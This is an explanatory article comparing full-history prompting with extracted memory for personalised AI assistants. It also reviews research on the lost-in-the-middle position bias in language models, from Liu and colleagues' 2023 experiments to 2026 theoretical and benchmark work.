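# Long context or extracted memory for personalised AI assistants, and the lost-in-the-middle problem

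## What a persistent assistant must recall, and two ways to supply it

A persistent assistant is a chat program built on a large language model that serves the same person over weeks or months and draws on earlier conversations when it answers. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing such memory, lists ChatGPT and Claude among the assistants that carry preferences and past conversations from one session to the next.

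A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it must store text about the user and select what to include in the prompt, the text the model receives for a single reply. In the full-history approach, the software resends every past conversation in one long prompt. In the extracted-memory approach, a model reads each conversation once and writes short statements about the user, such as "attends yoga three times a week". The software stores these statements, called memory strings, and later sends only the few relevant to the question.

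### Nothing carries over between calls

A user's messages do not change a model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input text into output text. OpenAI's guide for developers describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chat feels continuous because the program resends the conversation so far with every new message. In a sample exchange in Anthropic's *working with messages*, the first request contains only a greeting and comes to 12 tokens, the units in which models read text and providers bill for it. To ask a follow-up question, the program sends the greeting, the model's reply and the new question, for a total of 30 tokens. A developer can even make up the earlier replies, and the model has no record of its own to check them against.

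OpenAI will also look up the earlier exchange if the developer passes the identifier of the previous reply. That saves some programming, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input. Either way, a fact about the user can affect a reply only if it is in the prompt for that reply.

A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, though the ratio depends on the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is about 750,000 words with its older tokenizers and about 555,000 with its current one, so the same conversation takes up about a third more tokens on its newer models.

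The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting the instructions, the conversation, the new question and the reply, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most of the company's current models have a window of one million tokens, the others have 200,000, and accuracy tends to fall as the window fills. If the prompt alone is too long, Anthropic's API rejects it with an error. Chat applications may instead drop the oldest messages, and the user may never notice.

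Resending a long history also costs money every time. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, in which they store their computation for the unchanged opening part of a prompt and charge less for reusing it. The cached text still takes up just as much of the context window.

### How fast a history grows

In *ConvoMem Benchmark*, a Salesforce test of conversational memory, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) estimate that talking to an assistant for an hour a day produces about 100,000 tokens in four weeks. At that rate, a user fills a 200,000-token context window in about eight weeks and a one-million-token window in about forty.

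The estimate is a rule of thumb, and it looks low. It implies about 3,600 tokens an hour, or 45 words a minute from the user and the assistant together, but an assistant often writes several hundred words in one reply. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the main benchmark in this field, mixes simulated chats of at most ten exchanges with published ones. It has about 115,000 tokens in roughly 50 sessions and 1.5 million in 500, or 2,300 to 3,000 tokens a session, for conversations that would hardly fill an hour. ConvoMem's test histories reach three million tokens at 300 conversations, or around 10,000 each, and one such conversation a day would fill the million-token window in a little over three months. Forty weeks is therefore probably near the upper end for a user this talkative, and Anthropic's newer tokenizer alone would cut it to about thirty. The rest of the example keeps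 Pakhomov and colleagues' figure, which favours the full-history approach.

The size of the window also depends on where the model is used. For the Claude chat application, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for some models, 500,000 for others and 200,000 for the rest.

### One question, traced through both approaches

In August the user mentions that she does yoga twice a week. In November she mentions that she now goes three times. In December she asks how often she attends yoga classes, and the right answer is three times a week.

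This is a real item from LongMemEval. Vectorize, which makes a memory system called Hindsight, has published its system's run on the item and gives the dates as 11 August, 30 November and 14 December 2023. The user makes both remarks in passing, the first while asking for apps to reduce stress and the second while planning her working week. Wu and colleagues deliberately wrote their test conversations this way. In another of their examples, a user asks about insurance and so reveals that she has bought a car.

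If the hour-a-day user made the same remarks on the same dates, by 14 December she would have produced about 450,000 tokens since the August remark and about 50,000 since the November one.

Under the full-history approach, the software stores only the transcripts. It sends all 450,000 tokens in date order, with the date of each conversation, followed by today's date and the question. The reader, the model that answers from the text it receives, must find two passing remarks, connect them, and prefer the later one. It may find only the August remark. Accuracy can fall when the needed text sits in the middle of a long prompt, an effect known as "lost in the middle", and it can also fall because the prompt is long. The history also contains a distractor, a passage that resembles the needed information but does not answer the question. A week before she asks, the user discusses a survey she is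 designing on the effects of yoga, which includes answer options for how long people have practised.

With a window of 200,000 tokens, an application that drops the oldest text will have lost all the text from August. That does no harm here, because the November remark survives and is the one that counts. But if she had mentioned a nut allergy only once, in August, that mention would be lost too.

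With extracted memory, most of the work happens before she asks her question. After each conversation, an extractor (a model, often a smaller and cheaper one) reads the transcript and writes memory strings. Ideally, these include "attends yoga twice a week", dated August, and later "attends yoga three times a week", dated November. When she asks, the software retrieves the stored strings most relevant to her question, usually by one or both of two methods.

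Embedding search uses a small model to turn each string and the question into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It returns the strings closest to the question, so it can find a string about yoga when the question is about exercise. Keyword search scores each string by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It works well for names and exact terms but badly when the user rephrases, and in Wu and colleagues' comparison it found fewer of the needed passages than embedding search did.

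The reader then receives only the question and the selected strings. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) built such a system on the open-source framework Mem0. The histories averaged about 101,600 tokens, and the reader received about 1,000 tokens per question, roughly one per cent of the average history.

Their system got the yoga question wrong. Its store held "Yoga twice a week" from the earlier session but not the later change, so it answered twice a week. The same reader model, GPT-5-mini, answered correctly when given the full conversations. Hindsight got the question right in a run by its maker, Vectorize. It had stored both frequencies with their dates, retrieved 61 memory strings, and answered three times a week, adding that the figure had been two in August. This shows that extraction can preserve an update, though one question reported by the maker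 doesn't show how often Hindsight succeeds.

The two runs differ in what reached the reader, and information can be lost or distorted at several steps before that. The extractor may skip a user's passing remark. The software may merge the new statement into the old one badly, or store both without dates, so the reader has to guess which is newer. Retrieval may return the August string and miss the November one. Wu and colleagues saw two of these faults in commercial products in August 2024, when annotators typed test conversations into them by hand. Coze, an assistant platform, mostly failed to record the information. ChatGPT generally recorded it at once but altered it later while compressing what it had stored.

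The two methods also differ in how long a mistake lasts. A reader that overlooks the November remark in a full history may still find it on the next question, because the remark is still there. If the extractor skips it, the assistant can't recover it later unless the software also kept the transcripts.

### Seven kinds of recall

The yoga question tests recall of a fact that has changed. An assistant that handles it well may still fail at other kinds of recall, which benchmarks classify in slightly different ways. The examples below come from LongMemEval and ConvoMem.

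| Kind of recall | Earlier conversation | Later question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated fact | The user's daughter Emma got into Stanford | Which university is Emma attending? | Stanford |
| A changed fact | Yoga twice a week, later three times | How often do I go? | Three times a week |
| A date | Visits to two museum exhibitions | How many days passed between them? | Seven |
| Something the assistant said | The assistant recommended Linear, an issue tracker | Which tool did you recommend? | Linear |
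| A preference | The user enjoys working in React, a web framework | What should I use to build a dashboard? | Tools based on React |
| An unstated implication | The user broke an ankle and has a cast for six weeks | What should I do this weekend to relax? | Something that needs no walking |
| Something never said | John works in marketing and joined last March | What is John's phone number? | The conversations do not contain it |

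Recalling a stated fact is mostly easy when it comes from a single remark, but harder when the pieces are spread across conversations. In one ConvoMem example, a user buys 50 shares of a company, later buys 30 more, then sells 20, and asks how many she owns. The answer, 60, doesn't appear in any conversation. Most LongMemEval questions likewise need evidence from more than one session, and some need six.

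When a fact changes, the assistant must use the newer statement but keep the older one, because the user may well ask how often she went to yoga in the summer. Wu and colleagues' grading rule accepts a response that mentions the old figure as long as it gives the current one as the answer.

Dates come from the words of the conversation and the time stamp on the transcript, and a phrase like "last Tuesday" can't be dated without the time stamp. A model that keeps nothing between calls doesn't know today's date either, so the software has to supply it with the question. Extractors often discard the wording and time stamps needed to work out dates. For the museum question, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's system had kept only that the user was interested in art-themed day trips, and it answered zero days.

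It is easy to leave out what the assistant said, because the phrase "memory of the user" suggests facts about the user. Wu and colleagues had to drop questions about the assistant's statements from their test of commercial products, because in August 2024 neither ChatGPT nor Coze kept any information that the assistant had given. That was a design decision, and designs have since changed. The strings in Vectorize's run include the apps and books that the assistant had recommended. A full history includes the assistant's messages by default.

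An assistant often has to apply a user's preferences without being asked about them. For example, a user may ask for a dashboard without mentioning the framework they prefer. Graders therefore check replies against a short description of a good answer instead of a fixed phrase, and ConvoMem's grader marks a reply down for suggesting a different framework.

Unstated implications are harder still, because the user does not even raise the subject. The ankle remark and the weekend question share no significant words and are not close in meaning, so either form of retrieval can easily miss the remark. A full history includes it, but the model still has to identify it as relevant among months of other conversation. *MEME*, a benchmark from 2026, includes two tasks, Cascade and Absence, that involve dependencies between remembered facts. Six memory systems in their default configurations averaged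 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence, although they were adequate at plain retrieval.

The last kind, knowing that something was never said, is called abstention. LongMemEval tests it with 30 questions that rest on a false premise, which the assistant should decline to answer. A reader with the full history can in principle look through all of it and find nothing. A reader with only a handful of memory strings cannot tell from the prompt why a fact is missing. If no string mentions John's phone number, the user may never have given it, the extractor may have skipped it, or retrieval may have ranked it twenty-first when the software sends twenty.

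## The lost-in-the-middle finding and its causes

The full-history approach works only if the model can use a remark wherever it falls in a long prompt. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Lost in the Middle* by giving language models a question and a set of short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and moving that passage from the start of the prompt to the end. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage came first or last and lowest in between, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped. The paper was published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2024, and its title has become the name of the effect.

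Liu and colleagues varied both the position of the passage and the length of the prompt, so their results separate two effects. The position effect is the change in accuracy from moving the information within a prompt of fixed length, and the length effect is the change from adding more text.

### Moving one passage through the prompt

The questions were real Google queries, paired with answers that annotators had found in Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues kept the 2,655 questions whose answer came from an ordinary paragraph. For each question, they built prompts of 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens each. One passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a retrieval system chose as the most relevant-looking passages that did not contain the answer. The question came after the passages, and a response counted as correct if it included any of the annotators'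 answers. The prompts with 10, 20 and 30 passages averaged about 1,500, 2,900 and 4,400 tokens for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Two further conditions serve as baselines. In one, the model saw no passages and answered from what it had learned in training. In the other, it saw only the passage containing the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent for 20 passages, by the position of the answer passage.

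| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

The best-known result is for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the same 20 retrieved passages in the prompt, moving the one that contained the answer from first place to tenth lowered the model's accuracy by 22 points. At its worst, the model did slightly less well than with no passages at all. With 30 passages, a version of the model with a larger context window dropped further, to 50.5%.

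The other rows are less dramatic. Claude-1.3 varied by about four points from best to worst, and MPT-30B-Instruct, an open model, by four and a half. With 2,655 questions the sampling error is around one point, so these small dips are probably real. LongChat-13B, another open model, hardly recovered at the end, so its curve mostly slopes downward rather than forming a U.

For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, half the models in the table, prompt length reduced accuracy much more than the position of the right passage did. Claude-1.3 answered 76.1% of questions when it saw only the right passage. With nineteen distractors added and the right passage in the best position, it answered 60.1%, a loss of 16 points. MPT-30B-Instruct lost nearly 26 points in the same comparison. Citing the paper only for its U-shaped position curve leaves out this larger effect.

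Liu and colleagues tested whether the U-shaped accuracy curve would persist under other conditions. When they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, every model did better but was still less accurate when the answer was in the middle. To test whether the models had learned to treat search results as sorted by relevance, they shuffled the distractors and said in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly at the start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the curve remained U-shaped. A larger context window made no difference either. When a prompt fitted both the ordinary and extended versions of a model, their curves almost coincided. GPT-4 was more accurate than the other models but still had a U-shaped curve. They tested it on only 500 questions because the full set of experiments would have cost more than $6,000.

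These prompts were short for a personal assistant. The yoga user's history since August is about 450,000 tokens, a hundred times the longest prompt in the question-answering test, so the experiment can't show how deep the dip would be at that length. But the dip also occurs in short prompts. With ten passages, about 1,500 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 61.2% when the answer moved from the first passage to the fifth. A system that sends its reader 1,000 tokens of memory strings works at nearly the same scale, so its designers can't assume that a short prompt avoids the problem.

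### Exact matches and extra passages

A model answering questions from Wikipedia might fail in the middle because it misjudges what is relevant there. To test plain lookup, Liu and colleagues gave models lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier, which requires only an exact match. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct were less accurate and did worst on pairs in the middle. With 300 pairs, about 15,000 tokens, the lowest accuracy for the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger context window was 45.6%.

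That failure disappeared when the researchers put the query before the data as well as after it, and the same model scored 100% with 300 pairs. This is probably because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the query comes only at the end, the model has to process every pair before it reaches the query. When the query also comes first, the model can identify the matching pair as it reaches it.

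The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia questions. Accuracy rose a little when the answer passage came first and fell a little elsewhere. An exact match is easy to find once the model has the identifier, but nineteen distractors remain plausible even when the model has the question. An assistant's history is more like the Wikipedia task, since the survey about yoga resembles the remark about yoga classes.

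In its last experiment, "Lost in the Middle" dropped the guarantee that exactly one passage held the answer and retrieved increasing numbers of passages from Wikipedia. The chance that the prompt contained the answer kept rising long after the models' accuracy had levelled off. Reading 50 passages instead of 20 meant two and a half times as much text, but it raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about one point for Claude-1.3.

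### What Liu and colleagues ruled out

Companies usually train a model first on a large body of text and then on examples of instructions with good responses. These examples tend to begin with the instruction, which might teach a model to favour the start of a prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore compared MPT-30B before and after its instruction training. Both versions were most accurate when the relevant text was near the start or end of the prompt. Instruction training raised accuracy at every position and narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly ten points to about four, so it can't be the cause. The researchers suggested that the untuned model had learned to use early text by training on web pages laid out as questions and answers.

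The pattern depended on model size. In Meta's Llama-2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model showed only a bias towards recent text, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models showed a U-shape, performing better when the relevant text was at the beginning or end. The untuned 13-billion model had a 20-point gap between its best and worst positions. Further training on human feedback cut that gap to ten points but had little effect on the 70-billion model. Liu and colleagues think earlier studies found only a bias towards recent text because the models they tested were too small to use text at the beginning.

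"Lost in the Middle" also compares model architectures. GPT and Llama models are decoder-only, so each token attends only to the tokens before it. In an encoder-decoder model, an encoder reads the prompt and lets each token attend in both directions, and a decoder writes the reply. The accuracy of Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model, varied by only 1.9 points depending on where the answer appeared, as long as the prompt stayed within the 2,048 tokens used in training. On longer prompts, its accuracy dropped when the answer was in the middle, and Flan-T5-XXL, a related model, behaved similarly. This suggests that one-way attention is part of the cause, but that training also matters, because Flan-UL2's accuracy became uneven once prompts exceeded its training length.

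### Why early text gains influence

A transformer, the kind of network behind all these models, holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's representation, and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for each token, a weighted average of the representations available to it, with weights that sum to one. In a decoder-only model, a rule called the causal mask limits this average to the token itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next word from the last token's representation, so explaining the effect of position means explaining how much information from each earlier token has reached the last one by the final layer.

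A three-token prompt shows the effect of the mask. Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, roughly as in an untrained network. After one layer, the last token is an equal mix of all three. The next layer averages the three again, but the second token already contains a half share of the first, and the last contains a third. The first token's share of the last therefore rises to one third of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 61%. Each further layer adds more indirect routes from the first token to the last. The table shows the rounded percentage shares of the first, second and third tokens, and its right-hand column adds a feature described later.

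| Layers | Attention only | Half attention, half direct copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 67 |
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 24, 44 |
| 3 | 79, 18, 4 | 45, 25, 30 |
| 4 | 89, 10, 1 | 56, 24, 20 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the general form of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of masked attention, the first token's share tends to 100% as layers accumulate, for any text and any attention weights within fixed bounds. Every other token's share shrinks at least exponentially with depth, and faster the later the token appears. The proof assumes nothing about what the model has learned, but it uses a simplified network without the direct copying between layers that every real transformer has, and its conclusion is about unlimited depth. It also doesn't explain the U-shaped curve, because a network that followed it would remember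 only the start of the text.

Small trained networks partly showed the tendency. Wu and colleagues trained networks to match a query with one of eight labelled items, placing the right item at every position equally often. They then tested pairs of sequences that differed only in which of two identical items was the right one. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly. The gap between the middle and the end was much smaller than any gap involving the first item.

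### Why recent text gains influence

Attention as described so far takes no account of distance, so designers add a position encoding, a signal that indicates how far apart two tokens are. Common encodings favour nearby text. ALiBi subtracts from each attention score an amount proportional to the distance, so the weight falls exponentially as the distance grows. RoPE rotates the numbers that determine the score by an angle proportional to the token's position. Wu and colleagues showed that RoPE also reduces attention to distant tokens, though far more gently than ALiBi, assuming that a model relies on the slowest of these rotations.

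The encoding favours recent text within each layer, but the mask increasingly favours early text as layers are added. Wu and colleagues calculated the combined effect for ALiBi. After *t* layers, the influence of a token *d* places back is proportional to the number of routes it can take, the binomial coefficient C(*t* + *d*, *d*), multiplied by the penalty e^(−*md*), where *m* sets how steeply the encoding discounts distance. This product peaks at a distance of about *t* / (e^*m* − 1). With 30 layers and *m* = 0.1, the most influential token is about 285 places back. A steeper discount moves the peak towards the end of the prompt, and more layers move it towards the start.

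A curve with one peak somewhere inside the prompt is nearly the reverse of a U. Masking and position encodings have opposing effects, as many accounts of lost-in-the-middle say, but in this analysis those effects alone do not make the middle weakest.

The simplified network leaves out the residual connection. In a real transformer, each layer adds its result to the representation it received, so part of every token passes through unchanged, and the last token keeps much of itself from layer to layer. In the right-hand column of the table, where each layer is half attention and half copy, a U appears after two layers and after three. The last token is strong because it copies itself, the first is strong because many routes lead from it, and the second has neither advantage. By the fourth layer, the mask's effect outweighs the copying and the U is gone. Whether the mask and the residual connection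 produce a U depends on their relative strength.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) developed this into a theory and tested it on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They proved, under conditions that the models nearly met, that masking shifts influence towards the start, while stronger copying and an encoding that favours nearby text each shift it towards the end. They then measured the proportions of each layer's output that came from attention and from copying, and used these to predict how influence would spread over the prompt. They compared the predictions with each token's actual influence, measured as the sensitivity of the model's next-word prediction to small changes in that token.

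Herasimchyk and colleagues score each theory by roughly how far its predicted influence would have to move along the prompt to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the attention-only theory was off by 0.62 on average and the theory with measured proportions by 0.09. A fixed half-and-half mixture of attention and copying did almost as badly as the attention-only theory, at 0.60, as the fourth row of the small table would suggest for networks with dozens of layers. They also strengthened or weakened the attention part in six models, and the balance between start and end moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. The main measurements used prompts of only 256 tokens, with some at 2,048. In this theory, influence ends up wholly on the first token only if the layers' attention shares add up without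 limit as depth grows, whereas Wu and colleagues treated that collapse as unavoidable.

Layer-by-layer measurements seem at first to contradict the argument that the mask favours early text more with every layer. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, slid a ten-word window along ordinary texts, so that each word took every position in turn, and measured how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer. In four models, the last two words had a 30 to 40% share in the early layers, and this rose with depth until the last word accounted for nearly all of the contribution. The first words had a modest share that shrank with depth.

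The two methods, however, measure different things. Wu and colleagues measured how much of each original token reached the last one. Rahimi and colleagues measured which positions in the network still mattered from a given layer onwards. Since the prediction comes from the last token, whatever the model needs must have reached that position by the final layer, even if it began at the start of the prompt. Rahimi and colleagues' more useful result for explaining the cause is that the profiles hardly changed when they scrambled the words, with a correlation above 0.99 with the profiles from natural text. The bias belongs to the model and does not depend on the meaning of the text. A dip in the middle also became clearer in windows of 50 words.

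### From attention to wrong answers

Attention itself shows the same insensitivity to content. Because a token's attention weights must sum to one, its attention must go somewhere even when nothing is relevant. In trained models, a large part of it goes to the first token or two, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call these positions attention sinks. The usual explanation is that models learn to put attention they do not need on the first token. Wu and colleagues argue that the sink forms there because of the mask, which makes the first token the only one that every other token can attend to. In support, they cite experiments by others. When each token could attend only to a short window of recent tokens, the sink still formed at the start of the whole text and not at the start of each window. Replacing the formula that makes the weights sum to one with a formula that can set some weights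 to zero weakened the sinks.

*Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) supplied much of the missing link between attention sinks and wrong answers. The researchers repeated Liu and colleagues' test on Vicuna-7B, an open model, with 20 passages and the answer in the tenth. They recorded how much attention each passage received, averaged over all layers, and found that passages at both ends received more than those in the middle. This U-shaped pattern remained when they shuffled the passages, so it didn't depend on the passages' content. Content also affected attention, because the tenth position received more when it held the answer than when it held another passage.

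They then looked at 712 questions the model had got wrong. In 74% of them, the response was closest in wording to a passage from the half that had received more attention. The wrong answers often resembled the first passage, even when the passages had been shuffled into random order.

So far this is a correlation, and Hsieh and colleagues note that attention weights do not necessarily cause what a model writes. They found stronger evidence by removing the bias. They measured how much attention a meaningless dummy passage drew at each position and subtracted that amount from the attention the real passages received. With 20 passages and the answer in the middle, raw attention ranked the answer passage among its top three only 20.5% of the time, compared with 15% for random choice. After the subtraction, the figure was 68.3%. The model's attention had in effect distinguished the relevant passage,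 but the bias toward the two ends had hidden this. Applying the correction while the model was writing its response raised accuracy by up to 15 points across the models and tasks they tried. This is good evidence that the attention bias causes part of the loss, but it does not explain where the bias came from.

### The human curve, and training that rewards both ends

People who hear a list of words and then recall them in any order also do best on the first and last. Psychologists call this the serial-position effect, and they call the advantage for the first words primacy and for the last words recency. Liu and colleagues noted the similarity and found it surprising, because attention gives a transformer equal access to every token in its prompt, while a person has to remember the early words as the later ones arrive.

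Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, ran recall tests modelled on the human experiments and found that language models can also show an advantage for both early and late items. In Pythia, a family of openly published models of very different sizes, every model showed the early advantage but only some showed the late one. The late advantage differed even between two versions of the family, so it seems to depend on details of training.

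Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose paper has the same main title as Liu and colleagues', treated the resemblance to human recall as a clue to the cause. One explanation in psychology is that the human curve is a sensible adaptation. Recent information in news, email and conversation is more likely to be needed again, so favouring it helps. When every item is equally likely to matter, people can recall the most by starting from the beginning of the list. Salvatore and colleagues asked whether a language model would develop a U-shaped curve for the same reasons if its training required both kinds of recall.

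The researchers trained models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, which makes every position equally important. Another was to repeat only the last one to seven items, which makes the end more important. Models trained on the whole-list task recalled nearly everything and tended to start from the first item, while models trained on the last-few task favoured the end. When trained on both tasks together, two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama-3.2 1B, a larger model, still recalled the lists almost perfectly after the combined training, although it too began its recall from both ends. In another experiment, the models had to continue a sequence of symbols from a cue. The pattern was the same, with a much smaller dip in the middle for the Llama model.

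The experiment shows that the demands of training can produce the effect, because the curve changed when the task did, while the architecture and list length stayed the same. It does not establish that this is why commercial models have a U-shaped curve. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary training text rewards recall of the whole input compared with recall of the end, and they accept that other mixtures of tasks might have the same result. Lists of 64 unrelated nouns are also very different from a conversation.

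The work of Salvatore and colleagues does bear on the other proposed causes. T5, an encoder-decoder model trained on the whole-list task, had a flat recall curve and was equally likely to start recalling from any position. An older kind of network that reads only from left to right favoured the start of the list, as GPT-2 did. These results fit Liu and colleagues' result with Flan-UL2 and support one-way reading as a condition for primacy. In the decoder-only models, Salvatore and colleagues also switched off the attention layers that had a strong sink on the first token. Recall of the whole list fell, most for the first item, and the two GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve on the combined task. Recall of the last few items did not change significantly. In these models, sinks therefore contributed to recall specifically on the task that required the whole list, although other researchers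 have argued that sinks are largely idle.

Wu and colleagues had reached a similar view of training from experiments on small networks. When they trained on data in which the right item was always first or last, networks with a position encoding developed a U-shaped position bias, while networks with a mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the first position. Training on data with no preferred position, or with other preferences, did not produce the U-shape. In their setting, the architecture produced a bias towards the start, and the training data added the one towards the end.

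### Is the dip inevitable?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 reach conclusions that seem to conflict. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calls the effect "a structural inevitability of deep autoregressive transformers", which generate each token from the ones before it. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, conclude that the two features usually held responsible, the mask and the residual connections, make a U-shaped curve possible but not inevitable.

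Chowdhury's argument starts from an untrained network with random weights and extends the small table above to the limit of a very long prompt. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. With *H* layers of evenly spread masked attention and no copying, the influence of that position on the last token is (ln(1/*x*))^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!, where 1 is an even share. One layer gives 1 everywhere. Two layers give 4.6 at a point 1% of the way in, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0.1 near the end. Each additional layer concentrates more influence at the start. Copying adds a spike at the last token, which can reach the output without any averaging. Tokens in the middle have only mixed routes, copied at some layers and diluted at others.

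The derivation holds for random weights, and position encodings do not alter it, because rotating random numbers leaves them just as random. Chowdhury tested this on an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers. The measured profile had the predicted form, and removing the RoPE position encoding barely changed it.

The evidence that the bias is inevitable in trained models is thinner than the evidence that it exists before training. Using texts of 2,048 tokens, Chowdhury compared the untrained Qwen2 with the trained one. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training and about 1,000 times after it, so training deepened the dip in the middle. A separate run of 100 training steps showed the same tendency early on. Chowdhury plausibly explains that a position with little influence on the output also produces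 a weak learning signal, so the network is slow to learn to use it. But this is one small model trained in the ordinary way, and Chowdhury states that training aimed at the middle might overcome the bias.

Huan and Yuan allow any weights, including trained ones. They define a position's influence as the sensitivity of the model's error to small changes there. Under the mask, an early token can affect more of the later ones, which gives it more routes to the output. But contributions along different routes can cancel, so the extra routes increase its influence only if the contributions mostly add up. A residual connection carries influence back through the layers unchanged. This favours the end of the prompt only when the output already depends mainly on the end, as it does when a model predicts the next word from the last token. Huan and Yuan then give conditions under which both ends must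 have more influence than the middle. They present these conditions as sufficient, so a U-shaped pattern can also arise in other ways.

They also derive how the profile changes during training. A position's share of the total influence grows when its influence declines more slowly than the average. The equations don't require the middle's share to shrink, so training can deepen the dip or fill it in, depending on the training data.

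Huan and Yuan's simulations are much smaller than the claims about training might suggest, with 48 positions, 12 layers, a linear network and no language. Before training, the influence profile was clearly U-shaped, with a density of 3.2 at the start, 0.14 in the middle and 1.3 at the end (1 means even influence). A penalty on uneven influence flattened it almost completely. But the simulated network had a separate adjustable gain for every position, which a transformer does not, and Huan and Yuan treat the result as a check on the calculation. A more realistic measure, giving neglected positions more weight in training, hardly changed the dip.

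The two papers' mathematical claims are compatible, since Chowdhury proves a result about random weights, and Huan and Yuan deny only that it must hold for every set of weights. The disagreement is over what ordinary training does, and the experiments described above favour the conditional view. Salvatore and colleagues obtained primacy, recency or a U-shaped curve from the same GPT-2 architecture by changing only the task. Two Llama-2 models had differently shaped curves. Claude-1.3 looked up identifiers almost perfectly at every position, at an input length where GPT-3.5-Turbo failed more than half the time at its worst position.

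The theories also share a limitation, which is that they predict influence, while Liu and colleagues measured correct answers. Influence is how much a small change at one position would alter the output, and the theories either average it over ordinary text or derive it for no particular text. Hsieh and colleagues' results show how much influence and accuracy can differ, since a relevant passage in the middle drew more attention than its position alone would have given it. Even if the middle of the context had much less influence on average, a model could still find the one remark that matters there if the question identified it clearly enough. Chowdhury says explicitly that the quantity in the proof does not directly measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. Whether a current model's accuracy curve is flat or U-shaped therefore has to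 be established by testing its answers, because its architecture and context window don't settle this in advance.

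## Testing whether a current model still misses the middle

In the largest models of 2026, changing where a fact appears in a short prompt changes accuracy by only a few percentage points. Adding text lowers accuracy more, at least in some models, and most of that loss appears in prompts of several hundred thousand tokens. Developers need to know whether position or length is causing the errors, because reordering a prompt can only help with position, while cutting text mainly helps with length.

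A clean test changes only the position of the answer or only the amount of surrounding text. Many published long-context scores don't isolate either effect, because the longer prompts also contain harder problems.

### Position: small gaps in short prompts

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2023 experiment on newer models. Each prompt had 20 Wikipedia documents, with the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The researchers asked 500 questions in each language at each position and measured the gap between the best and worst positions. The table gives that gap in percentage points for models answering without a separate reasoning stage.

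| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, has the widest gap in every language. DeepSeek-V4 is about a thousand times larger and does well in English, but its gap in Arabic is nearly as wide as the small model's. An English test is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant will perform for users who write in Arabic.

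A gap of 2.1 points may be due to chance. The gap is the best position's score minus the worst's, so it can't be negative, and random variation alone makes it positive. Li and colleagues give no error margins. As a rough calculation, if one answer in twelve differed at random between any two positions, a model with no position preference would show an average gap of about two points on 500 questions. But most of the models did best with the answer near the start or end, and chance would not keep producing that pattern. There is probably still a dip in the middle, and it is small in the large models.

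The test was also easy because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random. Random documents are easier to rule out than ones that resemble the document containing the answer. When Liu and colleagues replaced similar documents with random ones in 2023, every model's accuracy rose. Li and colleagues' prompts were also far shorter than a prompt containing months of conversation.

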